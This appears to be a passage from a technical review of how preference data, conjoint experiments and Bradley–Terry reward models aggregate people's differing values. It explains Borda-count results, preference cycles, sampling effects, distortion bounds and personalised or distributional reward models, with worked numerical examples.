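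An additive model cannot represent such a refusal, because every weight is finite and enough of one attribute always makes up for the loss of another. Suppose 30% of people would never accept human review of their conversations. The other 70% don't mind it, and each extra dollar a month lowers their utility by 0.1. A researcher asks everyone to choose between an assistant with human review and a private one that costs $5 or $20 more a month, then fits a logit with one set of weights.

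| Extra price of the private assistant | People who choose it | Prediction of the logit |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 56% | 56% |
| $20 | 38% | 38% |
| $100 (not in the survey) | 30% | 1% |

The logit fits both observed percentages perfectly and estimates that privacy is worth about $10 a month. But privacy is worth nothing to 70% of this population, and the other 30% would not give it up at any price. A company that relied on the model would expect almost everyone to accept human review if privacy cost $100.

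A latent class model could find the 30%, but it could not distinguish a refusal to give up privacy from a very high price for it. If the members of a class choose privacy in every task, a larger weight on privacy always fits slightly better, so the software stops at a large, arbitrary weight. To learn more, the researcher would have to offer enormous discounts, which respondents might not take seriously.

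People with a protected value may still have a complete ranking if they choose *lexicographically*, comparing options on the most important attribute first and using the others only to break ties. The three types of people in the assistant example chose this way. Additive weights could reproduce their choices because each feature was either present or absent, but they can't reproduce lexicographic choices when a less important attribute, such as price, can grow without limit.

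Some people have no complete ranking of their options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good. If they pick each country half of the time in a survey, a logit model assigns both the same utility and predicts that a slightly higher salary in one would make them choose it more often. In reality, they may be as torn as before.

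*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) concludes that preference data cannot reveal people's values when they can't compare two options, because there is no preference to find. Researchers could at least detect the problem by slightly improving one option and checking whether the answers change, or by letting people say that they can't compare the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest models that keep a separate score for each value, or give each option a range of utilities instead of a single number.

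### Choices without reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also have a broader objection, which applies even to people who can rank all the options. A preference only orders two options. It can mean that someone would choose one of them, likes it more, or judges it better all things considered, but it doesn't include the reason. Concepts such as honesty and helpfulness have far more content. To judge whether an answer is helpful, you have to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the answer makes it easier. In their account, people evaluate the options by several such standards, weigh the results against each other where they can, and then decide, but the experiment records only the decision.

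These experiments record what people choose but not why, and the reasons matter when circumstances change. Suppose two people prefer an assistant that refuses to suggest a dose of medicine. One fears that it would get the dose wrong, and the other thinks that only doctors should decide. They make the same choice, but they would disagree about an assistant that never made mistakes. A conjoint experiment can partly distinguish these reasons by varying accuracy separately and checking whether the preference for refusal disappears when the assistant is accurate, but this works only for reasons the researcher thought of in advance.

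*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that many of the comparisons developers use to train AI systems contain largely nonsensical conversations and ask people to pick the less absurd of two unrealistic examples. Such choices would be weak evidence about values even if preferences were all that mattered.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align AI systems with norms that suit their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected agree on. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* responds that the same difficulty remains, because the norms of a role can be incommensurable too. For example, an assistant that should be both honest and kind still has to decide what to say to someone who has written a bad novel.

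There is a good case for asking people to make choices rather than give reasons. People can easily endorse honesty, privacy and safety all at once, but a choice makes them show which they would give up. Abdel Haq and colleagues note that people may say relationships matter more to them than income and then take the better-paid job. But a survey choice is still a kind of talk, because respondents don't have to live with the sacrifice they choose.

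### What people mean by truthfulness

In the PRISM survey, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote a few sentences instructing an AI model how to behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted the answers by the values they mentioned. Forty-nine percent of respondents asked for truthfulness, and no other value reached 25%.

People who explained what they meant by truthfulness wanted different things. Some wanted all sides of a question so they could make up their own minds. Others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and a few wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. A conjoint experiment that listed "truthful" as a single attribute would combine all these meanings into one weight.

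Many instructions also had conditions. One respondent wanted no abusive language "unless expressly requested", and others listed things an AI should never do. An experiment can capture a condition only if it varies the user's request as well as the AI's answer. Respondents also disagreed about some values. Of the 229 who mentioned how human an AI should seem, 57% wanted it to be more human-like and 33% wanted the opposite.

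The answers can also be used to check surveys that supply a list of values. Only 2% of respondents asked for privacy, which ranked first among the 11 principles in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*. The two surveys asked different questions, but a value can evidently seem important on a list without being among the first things that come to mind. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale caution against treating unmentioned values as unimportant, since people may leave out whatever they take for granted.

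Written answers have their own weaknesses. Two people who independently coded a sample agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the different ideas of truthfulness may also be compatible, because an assistant can both cite experts and describe opposing views. Researchers would need to make people choose between these approaches to learn how deep the disagreement is.

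Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 of the conversations that PRISM respondents had with AI models. Twelve responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to show how common this is. But people who can't spot an error can't choose the accurate answer, however much they value truth, so here what they say they want is better evidence of their values than what they choose.

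### Language models as respondents

Some researchers hope to avoid the cost of surveys by asking language models to answer as people would. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, tested this approach on six published conjoint studies. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, received each original respondent's demographic details and were asked to choose from the same profiles.

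All five models passed the tests of how often each attribute level appeared among the chosen profiles. At least one of these tests is too easy to mean much, because a model that answered at random would have passed it. For an attribute with two equally common levels, the strongest possible preference puts one level in 75% of chosen profiles, and random choice puts it in 50%. These results are 0.18 apart on the measure that Hung and colleagues used, which is within their limit of 0.3.

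The models did worse on harder tests. They often got the direction of an AMCE right, but their typical error in its size frequently exceeded 5 points, about as large as a typical AMCE. They predicted differences between groups of people even less accurately, and no model predicted individuals' choices well enough to pass. Different models could also lead to different conclusions about the same experiment. These were inexpensive models, not the strongest available, but the original results may have been in their training data, which would have given them an unfair advantage.

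Abdel Haq and colleagues ruled out that advantage by testing GPT-5.4 on a survey with unpublished results. They showed Americans pairs of life stories that differed in income, length of life, hardship at work and much else, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

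A model can get that result by always picking the more popular story in each pair. If 70% of people prefer one story, two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time, while a model that picks the favourite agrees with 70% of people. Picking the favourite is still an achievement, and Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 did so in 86% to 92% of pairs. The amounts of income it would trade for a longer life or an easier job were within 50% of the human figures. This is accurate enough for trying out a survey design, but the margin is wide for anyone who needs the actual amounts.

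A language model can learn what people want from life from centuries of writing about money, work and death, but it has much less writing to learn from about how an AI agent should handle people's savings. Its answers to such questions also partly reflect how its developer trained it to behave. Developers who used those answers to decide what the public wants from AI could therefore mistake the effects of their own earlier decisions for public opinion.

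## Does a reward model inherit the problems of a conjoint average?

A reward model gives each response a single score, so when annotators disagree, that score has to combine their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard Bradley–Terry training combines them by Borda count, the voting rule that Abramson and colleagues found underlies the AMCE. Reward models therefore share some of the AMCE's weaknesses and have others that a randomised experiment avoids.

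The theorem concerns a fixed set of responses. Let p(a, b) be the share of annotators who prefer response a to response b. The Borda count of a is the average of p(a, b) over all responses b. Suppose the developer picks pairs uniformly at random, collects unlimited comparisons and lets the model give each response any score. The fitted model then scores a above b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. This holds even if no annotator chooses the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

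At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each response must equal its actual win rate. If a response won more often than predicted, raising its score would improve the fit. All responses face the same set of opponents, so a response that wins more often gets a higher score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from richer families and find the information a slight nuisance. When users compare two responses that differ only in whether they include it, 80% choose the one without it, so the reward model scores the other lower. The chatbot then learns to leave the information out, and the other 20% of users may never learn how they could afford college.

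With two responses, a Borda count is a majority vote, and in this case the majority overrides a minority with far more at stake. With more responses, a minority can also override the majority.

### When some responses are more common

A language model writes some responses much more often than others, so real comparisons are rarely uniform. The theorem extends to this case by a short derivation. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from a distribution q. Write û_a for the score of response a, and σ(x) for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). With unlimited data, the training loss is

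L = −Σ_a Σ_b q(a) × q(b) × p(a, b) × log σ(û_a − û_b)

and its slope with respect to û_a is

q(a) × Σ_b q(b) × [σ(û_a − û_b) − p(a, b)]

At the minimum this slope is zero for every response, which gives

Σ_b q(b) × p(a, b) = Σ_b q(b) × σ(û_a − û_b)

The left side is the probability that a beats an opponent drawn from q. The right side increases with û_a, and it is the same function of the score for every response. A response with a larger left side must therefore have a higher score. Any finite optimum ranks responses by their expected Borda score under q, the quantity behind the AMCE. (If one response won every contest, no finite score would be high enough.)

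*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result and traces the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. The result covers only the order of the scores. An AMCE is a difference between average Borda scores, but a reward model stretches the Borda scale unevenly, so the distances between its scores have a different meaning.

Developers often add a penalty for large scores to keep them finite. The penalty doesn't change the order of the scores if all responses are sampled equally often. If some are sampled less often, it pulls their scores towards zero more strongly and can change the order, unless the developer also weights the penalty by q.

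For example, suppose a prompt has eight possible responses, which differ in whether they draw on an earlier conversation (A), link to sources (B) and offer a moral opinion (C). The three types of people from the assistant example have the same priorities as before, so everyone wants B and 70% would rather not have A.

| Features of the response | Mean rank (1 is best) | Contests won, all responses equally common | Contests won, B and C each in 95% of responses |
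|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2.9 | 70% | 44% |
| B and C | 3.4 | 64% | 61% |
| A and B | 3.6 | 61% | 46% |

When all eight responses are equally common, the response with features A, B and C gets the highest score, although 70% of people prefer the same response without A. The fitted model also predicts that most people would choose the version with A. When 95% of responses have B and 95% have C, the response without A gets the highest score, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

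However, the majority's view is less clear than the 70% figure suggests. Although 70% of people prefer "B and C" to "A, B and C", and 70% prefer "A, B and C" to "A and B", 60% prefer "A and B" to "B and C". These preferences form a cycle, so any ranking of the three responses goes against at least one majority.

### Preferences that no set of scores can match

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a simple example of a preference cycle that a reward model's scores cannot match. Two-thirds of people prefer response 1 to response 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. To match these two-to-one odds, each response's score would have to exceed the next one's by log 2, or about 0.69, so the differences around the cycle would add up to 2.08. But the differences between any three scores around a cycle must add up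 to zero.

A cruder model that treated two of these responses as identical would avoid the cycle but miss a real difference between them. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's error into error from lost distinctions and error from conflicting preferences. In their experiments with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, describing the options in more detail reduced the first and increased the second. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

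A single set of scores can fail even without a cycle. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes two equally large groups of people, each following its own Bradley–Terry model. The table shows each group's utility from three responses.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
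| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

In the pooled data, people choose response 1 over response 2 in 49.8% of comparisons, and response 2 over response 3 in 52.0%. Scores that matched both figures would predict that response 1 beats response 3 in 51.8% of comparisons, but it does so in 57.5%.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out when the Bradley–Terry model is exact. It is exact if every response can be assigned a positive number h such that, for any two responses a and b to the same prompt, people chose a over b exactly h(a)/h(b) times as often as they chose b over a.

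One way to meet the condition is to draw the preferred and rejected responses independently from separate sources, such as a strong and a weak language model. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often the preferred source produces it to how often the rejected source does. The condition may well fail if somebody writes each preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the two are then closely related.

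Pukdee and colleagues show that when the model isn't exact, training finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the true percentages, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. (They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.) The fit will therefore be best for common pairs and may be poor for rare ones.

This weighting can decide which response scores highest. Suppose the first two responses in Shirali and colleagues' example are equally common. If response 3 makes up 2% of the sample, response 2 scores highest, but if it makes up 4%, response 1 does. This would happen even with unlimited data. Such a small change can reverse the order because people are almost evenly split between responses 1 and 2, although the two responses' average utilities are much further apart.

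Pukdee and colleagues also trained a reward model on each of four public datasets, using 10,000 comparisons from each, and tested all four models on general requests from one of the datasets. The model trained on that dataset was right 82% of the time, compared with 74% and 75% for the two trained on data that emphasised safety. Those two datasets gave little information about the contrasts that mattered in the test. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

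### Counting paraphrases as opponents

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer. By the derivation above, the extra copies increase that answer's share of q and so change the opponents that other responses face. Suppose a developer adds three paraphrases of the response with B and C to the eight responses in the earlier example and samples all eleven equally often. The response with all three features then drops from first place to third, winning 59% of its contests, behind the response with A and B (61%) and the one with B and C (60%).

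In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that ordinary reward training is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way. To demonstrate this, they had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The trained reward model gave the highest average score to descriptions focused on romance. After they added near-duplicates to the data, descriptions focused on art had the highest average score.

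One proposal is to weight each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. Adding a near-duplicate of a response then mostly splits the existing weight between the two. In an example with points on a square, one corner has a weight of 0.375 alone, and the corner and its near-duplicate have a combined weight of about 0.42. The weighted method also kept the scores for the three Paris topics roughly stable.

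The demonstration shows that duplicates can matter, but Procaccia and colleagues chose it to make the problem visible and don't estimate how common it is. The solution also depends on how the developer measures the distance between two responses, as Halpern and colleagues point out. Two medical answers that differ only by the word "not" are close by many measures, but a developer wouldn't want to treat them as copies.

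### How much can pooling cost?

The response with the highest Borda score may have a much lower average utility than the best response. Suppose 19% of people get 1 unit of utility from response a and nothing from response b, while the other 81% get 0.1 units from b and nothing from a. If people choose according to a logit model in which they pick the worse option 1% of the time when the difference is 1 unit, each response wins about half of the comparisons. But the average utility is 0.19 for a and 0.08 for b. A developer who sees only one anonymous choice per person can't tell which response is better on average.

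Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure such losses by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility that a training method achieves. They call the worst case of this ratio the method's *distortion*. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

where β measures how consistently people choose the better option and utilities lie between 0 and 1. With the 1% error rate above, β is 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34. If nothing restricts how far training can move the language model, it ends up always giving the response with the highest Borda score. The distortion is then at most the square of the limit, or about 5.5.

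In practice, developers restrict how far training can move the language model from its starting point, and this can make the worst case much worse. Suppose almost all comparisons involve a popular response c, so the scores of responses a and b depend mainly on how often each beats c. A tiny minority loves b and gives it a few wins, while the majority likes a somewhat better than b but hardly ever chooses either over c. Response b can therefore score higher than a, even though a is much better on average. If the original language model almost never writes c, training can only shift the balance between a and b, and it makes b more likely relative to a. In such cases, the distortion grows exponentially with β.

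The derivation of the Borda result also requires the developer to draw the two responses in a pair independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that without this condition the distortion has no upper limit. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, because it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

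*Nash learning from human feedback* keeps the distortion within the 2.34 limit in all these settings. This method looks for a mixture of responses that, on average, ties or beats every other mixture the language model could produce, without using the scores. These are worst-case results, so typical losses may be much smaller. They also rely on putting everyone's utility on the same 0-to-1 scale, which choices alone can't justify.

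### Length, style and content

Unlike the attributes in a conjoint experiment, the features of ordinary AI responses don't vary at random, so a reward model can attribute the effect of one feature to another. Suppose annotators always choose the more accurate response and choose at random if two are equally accurate. Half of all responses are long, and 80% of the long ones are accurate, compared with 20% of the short ones. Annotators will then choose a long response over a short one 80% of the time, even though none of them cares about length. If length is easier to detect than accuracy, a reward model may reward length, and training may then produce long responses that are wrong.

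Several studies have tried to identify which features of a response are associated with annotators' choices, often using HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators compared pairs of responses for either helpfulness or harmlessness. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), researchers used one language model to suggest features, such as assertiveness, and another to judge which response showed more of each. They then ran a regression on 15,000 comparisons to estimate how each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, with the others held constant. Most of the estimated effects were only weakly correlated with each other, but the researchers warn that the estimates for some closely related features may be unreliable.

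*Dataset Featurization* (2025) reports a similar analysis with 50 automatically generated features and a linear model. In HH-RLHF, educational content had the largest positive weight (0.28), followed by a structure with clear sections (0.21). In SHP, a dataset of Reddit posts, the largest positive weights were for conveying surprise (0.22) and for being longer and more detailed (0.17). A reward model may therefore learn to reward different features depending on where its comparisons come from.

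Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models to predict the choices in HH-RLHF. Using only the text, all scored below 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best result rose to 0.84 when they added four simple measurements: the response's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it refused the request. Each measurement had only a weak effect by itself, but their combinations mattered. The improvement shows that these measurements help predict choices, but they could do so even if annotators were responding to something else correlated with them.

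Researchers can also examine a reward model's internal activity. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) splits this activity into many separate features and uses GPT-4o to describe what activates each one. Features for structured, analytical content and for ethical considerations such as privacy were more active in responses that people preferred. These are also correlations. To separate the effect of length from that of accuracy, researchers would have to write short and long versions of both accurate and inaccurate answers, as in a conjoint experiment.

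### Scoring whole responses in context

Reward models have an advantage over a single AMCE because they score a complete response to a particular prompt. An AMCE for autonomy averages over restaurant bookings and pensions, whereas a reward model can give an AI system a high score for acting alone in one case and a low score in the other. It can also pick up combinations of features that were not included in a conjoint table. The Borda result then applies to each prompt separately, so preferences about restaurant bookings need not affect the scores for pensions.

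This flexibility is limited because the reward model can't learn a separate score for every response. Most responses appear in only one comparison, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that, when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can give the lower score to a response that every annotator prefers. This can happen because the same weights have to fit all the comparisons, and a better fit elsewhere can outweigh a unanimous preference. A true Borda count never contradicts a unanimous preference between two responses.

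Siththaranjan and colleagues checked how closely a trained model follows the Borda count in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option's utility equalled its number below 0.8, but above 0.8 it was twice the number half of the time and zero the other half, depending on a factor hidden from the model. Every option's average utility therefore equalled its number, and option 1 had the highest average. But its Borda count only matched that of option 0.45, and the learned scores closely followed the Borda counts.

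Training on the scores can turn a slight preference among annotators into nearly uniform behaviour by the language model. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(k × score) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The number k sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose two responses are equally common at first and their scores differ by 0.2, which corresponds to a 55% preference. After training, the language model will give the preferred response 55% of the time if k is 1, 88% if k is 10, and 98% if k is 20.

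Training also changes which responses people compare next, just as developers who act on a survey can change the products that its results depend on. In the three-type example, if training makes links and moral opinions nearly universal, a second reward model based on new comparisons will score the response without A above the one with all three features. Training on its scores will then counteract a change that the first reward model caused.

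### The case for Borda

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that under uniform sampling, a response's Borda count is its average percentile in people's rankings. Everybody's percentiles cover the same range, so people can't gain influence by caring more, or by claiming to. This is bad for the students who need the Pell Grant, but it stops a small group with extreme preferences from controlling the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

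Annotators can still gain influence by misreporting their order of preference. An annotator who wants a particular response to win can vote against its strongest rival in every comparison, even when they think the rival is the better of the two responses shown.

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones. Critics reply that it rewards blandness. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the highest Borda count but the lowest average utility. If everyone must get the same length, medium still seems a reasonable choice, because two-thirds of people prefer it to long summaries and two-thirds prefer it to short ones, but the compromise is unnecessary if users can choose the length.

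Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four answers as options and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each. The option with the highest Borda count was the second or third choice of each group, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. A moderate change in how often each option appeared also changed the Borda winner. Respondents were describing their own plans, not choosing an answer for everyone, so the example shows only that real opinions can be divided in a way that lets these problems arise.

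Other voting rules have drawbacks too. Many developers use only the majority's choice for each pair. Halpern and colleagues note that training then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. In the three-type example, this rule also picks the response with A, B and C, which wins six of its seven contests and loses only to the response with B and C. No response wins all seven, because the majorities form a cycle.

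Pooling is harmless when annotators agree, as they mostly do about spelling or arithmetic, and it can be harmless even when they disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent, follow the same distribution for every response, and can differ from one another by small amounts. These conditions could roughly hold for differences in taste that affect all responses about equally. They fail for the Pell Grant because one response matters far more to some students than to others.

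*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) shows that reward-based training and Nash learning produce almost the same language model when a single set of scores nearly fits the pooled preferences. But a good fit doesn't make the result good for people. The Pell Grant example has only two responses, so two scores can match the pooled choices exactly, and both methods would steer the chatbot away from mentioning the grant.

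## Can models of differing preferences repair reward models?

If the developer of the Pell Grant chatbot knew which users came from poorer families, it could easily fix the chatbot by fitting one reward model to those users' choices and another to everyone else's. Usually nobody has recorded this, so the developer has to infer from the choices how people differ. Choice modellers have long faced the same problem, and the main proposals for reward models resemble their solutions.

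| Choice model | Counterpart in reward learning | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Latent classes | Mixture of reward models | A few groups, each with its own scores |
| Mixed logit | Shared features with weights for each user | Every user's own weights |
| Thurstone's model with a different amount of noise for each option | Distributional preference learning | How much the scores for each response vary, but not between whom |

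### A language model for each type of annotator

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, combine latent classes with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO is a common alternative to RLHF that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Instead, it scores each response by how much more likely training has made it:

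score = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

where β is a constant.

Their method, EM-DPO, trains several copies of the language model, one for each type of annotator the developer expects. It uses the expectation-maximisation algorithm for latent classes, except that the maximisation step retrains every copy on all the comparisons, weighted by how likely each annotator is to belong to that copy's type. Suppose two types are equally common, and one copy assigns a probability of 70% to each choice an annotator made, while the other assigns 50%. The probability that the annotator belongs to the first copy's type is 58% after one choice and 97% after ten.

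Chidambaram and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 simulated annotators, who each answered 32 poll questions according to the distribution of opinion in one of four countries. The table shows how often the models predicted choices correctly, using the best copy for each country.

| | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
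| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Separate models, countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

Even knowing the countries hardly improved accuracy, so this test left little room for any method to improve it. EM-DPO increased the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses by 29% to 39%, but a model can widen this gap by becoming more confident without becoming more accurate.

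*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain with 60 simulated raters and 971 comparisons. Twenty raters preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones, and they followed these preferences 80% to 85% of the time. The researchers grouped the raters into three clusters by the content and length of the answers they preferred, then trained a reward model on each cluster. Accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

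However, the initial single reward model did worse than a coin toss, so it is a weak baseline. The clusters matched the true groups only moderately, scoring 0.443 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. This is a poor result because the groups differed mostly in how long they liked their answers, and the clustering used length.

### Weights for each user

The counterpart of a mixed logit lets every user put different weights on a shared set of features:

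score for a user = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

In Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues' *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), a neural network learns the features from many people's comparisons, so nobody has to choose features such as length or humour in advance. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and estimates only that person's weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression and takes few answers. Barreto and colleagues found that the benefit over a single reward model grew with the number of raters and with how much they disagreed. If people agree, the more flexible model may need more data than a single reward model to reach the same accuracy.

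Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same kind of score and describe how to fit it.

1. They put the choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. Most cells are empty.
2. They approximate this table by the product of two smaller ones, which hold the users' weights and the responses' features. A standard technique called singular value decomposition gives a rough first version.
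3. They adjust both tables to make the observed choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. Without the rough version as a starting point, the results vary a lot from one training run to another.
4. For a new user, they repeatedly ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict from the current estimate, then update the weights.

Ten to 20 answers are enough to adapt a language model's responses to the user. In tests with users simulated by language models, the personalised reward model beat a standard one after only five answers. Real people preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's usual ones 67% of the time. This is encouraging, but the figure alone doesn't show how much of this preference was due to personalisation, since people might also prefer responses adapted to what nearly everybody likes over the usual ones.

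The penalty on large weights also has the side effect of pulling uncertain weights towards zero, as if new users were indifferent to everything. A mixed logit instead shrinks uncertain weights towards the population average.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, avoid fitting weights for each new user. They give examples of the user's choices to a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, and it predicts the rest. They prove that a simple version stays biased even with unlimited examples, because it relies on an average of the user's choices that levels off as preferences get stronger. With a single feature that is either better or worse by one unit, the average is 0.46 for someone whose weight is 1 and 0.96 for someone whose weight is 4. A network that has learned to convert 0.46 to a weight of 1, and scales other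 averages in proportion, will estimate the second person's weight as about 2.1 instead of 4.

Sun and colleagues show that response times can remove this bias. They also conclude that adaptation from choices alone is impossible even for expressive networks, but their proof covers only one layer that scales in proportion. A network that learned the shape of the curve could convert 0.96 back to 4.

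### A spread of scores without any people

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning for data that contain no information about annotators. It gives each response a range of scores instead of one. In the simpler of their two versions, the scores of response a follow a normal distribution with mean μ_a and standard deviation σ_a, and

P(a over b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

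where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model can recognise a divisive response because it beats strong opponents, and loses to weak ones, more often than its average score would suggest. Suppose a response has a mean of 0, and its opponents have means of −1 and +1 and standard deviations of 1. If the response's own standard deviation is 0.5, it beats the weaker opponent 81% of the time and the stronger one 19% of the time. If its standard deviation is 2, the figures are 67% and 33%.

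Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on real annotators' choices from HH-RLHF, without giving the model information about whether annotators had been asked to judge helpfulness or harmlessness. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses rather than from hidden factors such as the instructions. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together, so the method detected the conflict between the two instructions. Their other version of the method gave lower shares in the same order (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so the shares are useful for comparing datasets but not as absolute measures of disagreement.

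They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and checked whether each reward model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one. The table shows results for models trained on both kinds of data, using the other version of the method.

| | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
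| Distributional model, ranking by average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional model, ranking by the lowest 1% of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking by the lowest scores works here because a harmful answer may score high on helpfulness but low on harmlessness, and the developer wants the low scores to determine the ranking. But this rule does not always protect minorities. Suppose that reading about the Pell Grant lowers richer students' utility by 1 unit and raises poorer students' by 10. If everyone gets 0 from a response that omits the grant, the lowest utility is −1 with the information and 0 without it, so the rule favors omitting it. If everyone instead gets 0 from a response that mentions the grant, omitting it gives richer students 1 and poorer students −10, so the rule favors mentioning it. Students would make the same choices in both cases, so we can't tell from their choices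 which description is right.

### What one answer per person leaves out

Both mixtures and user-specific weights require data that show how people differ. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one anonymous comparison per person can't reveal these differences, however many people answer. If half the population has certain weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, every comparison comes out at 50%, as it would if everyone were indifferent. Shirali and colleagues prove that without information about annotators, no method that minimises an average loss, including maximum likelihood, can reliably estimate how much people's preferences vary.

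Adding a third option can reveal the difference. Suppose half of people get utilities of 2, 0 and −2 from a candid, a balanced and a tactful assistant respectively, and the other half get −2, 0 and 2.

| | Any two assistants | Candid, balanced and tactful offered together |
|---|---|---|
| Divided population | 50% each | 44%, 12% and 44% |
| Everyone indifferent | 50% each | 33% each |

Few people in the divided population choose the balanced assistant, because nearly everyone likes one of the others better. Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues to show that one three-way choice per person can reveal the whole distribution of weights, even if the choices are anonymous. The theorem requires utility to be a weighted sum of known features, with logit noise. The features must vary continuously, people's tastes must be unrelated to the options they see, and extreme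 weights must be rare enough. According to *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), three-way choices are also needed when utilities follow a normal distribution, because comparisons of two responses can't reveal whether people who like one response also tend to like another.

The improvement may be small in practice. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people of three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and each person made one choice. Three-way choices raised EM-DPO's accuracy for the opposite types from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both. Models trained on people whose types were known reached 76% and 77%.

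Linking two answers from the same person also helps. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the developer can ask about any combination of them. One comparison per person shows, for each set of weights, only how many more people have those weights than have the exact opposite. Since opposite weights also cancel in an average, this is enough to find the average weights, and so the response with the highest average utility, but not how much people's weights differ. Two comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of weights, as does one comparison if people can also say whether their preference is strong.

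This doesn't contradict the finding that comparisons can't generally identify the best response on average, because Ge and colleagues give everyone's weights the same overall magnitude, which in effect assumes that everyone cares equally in total.

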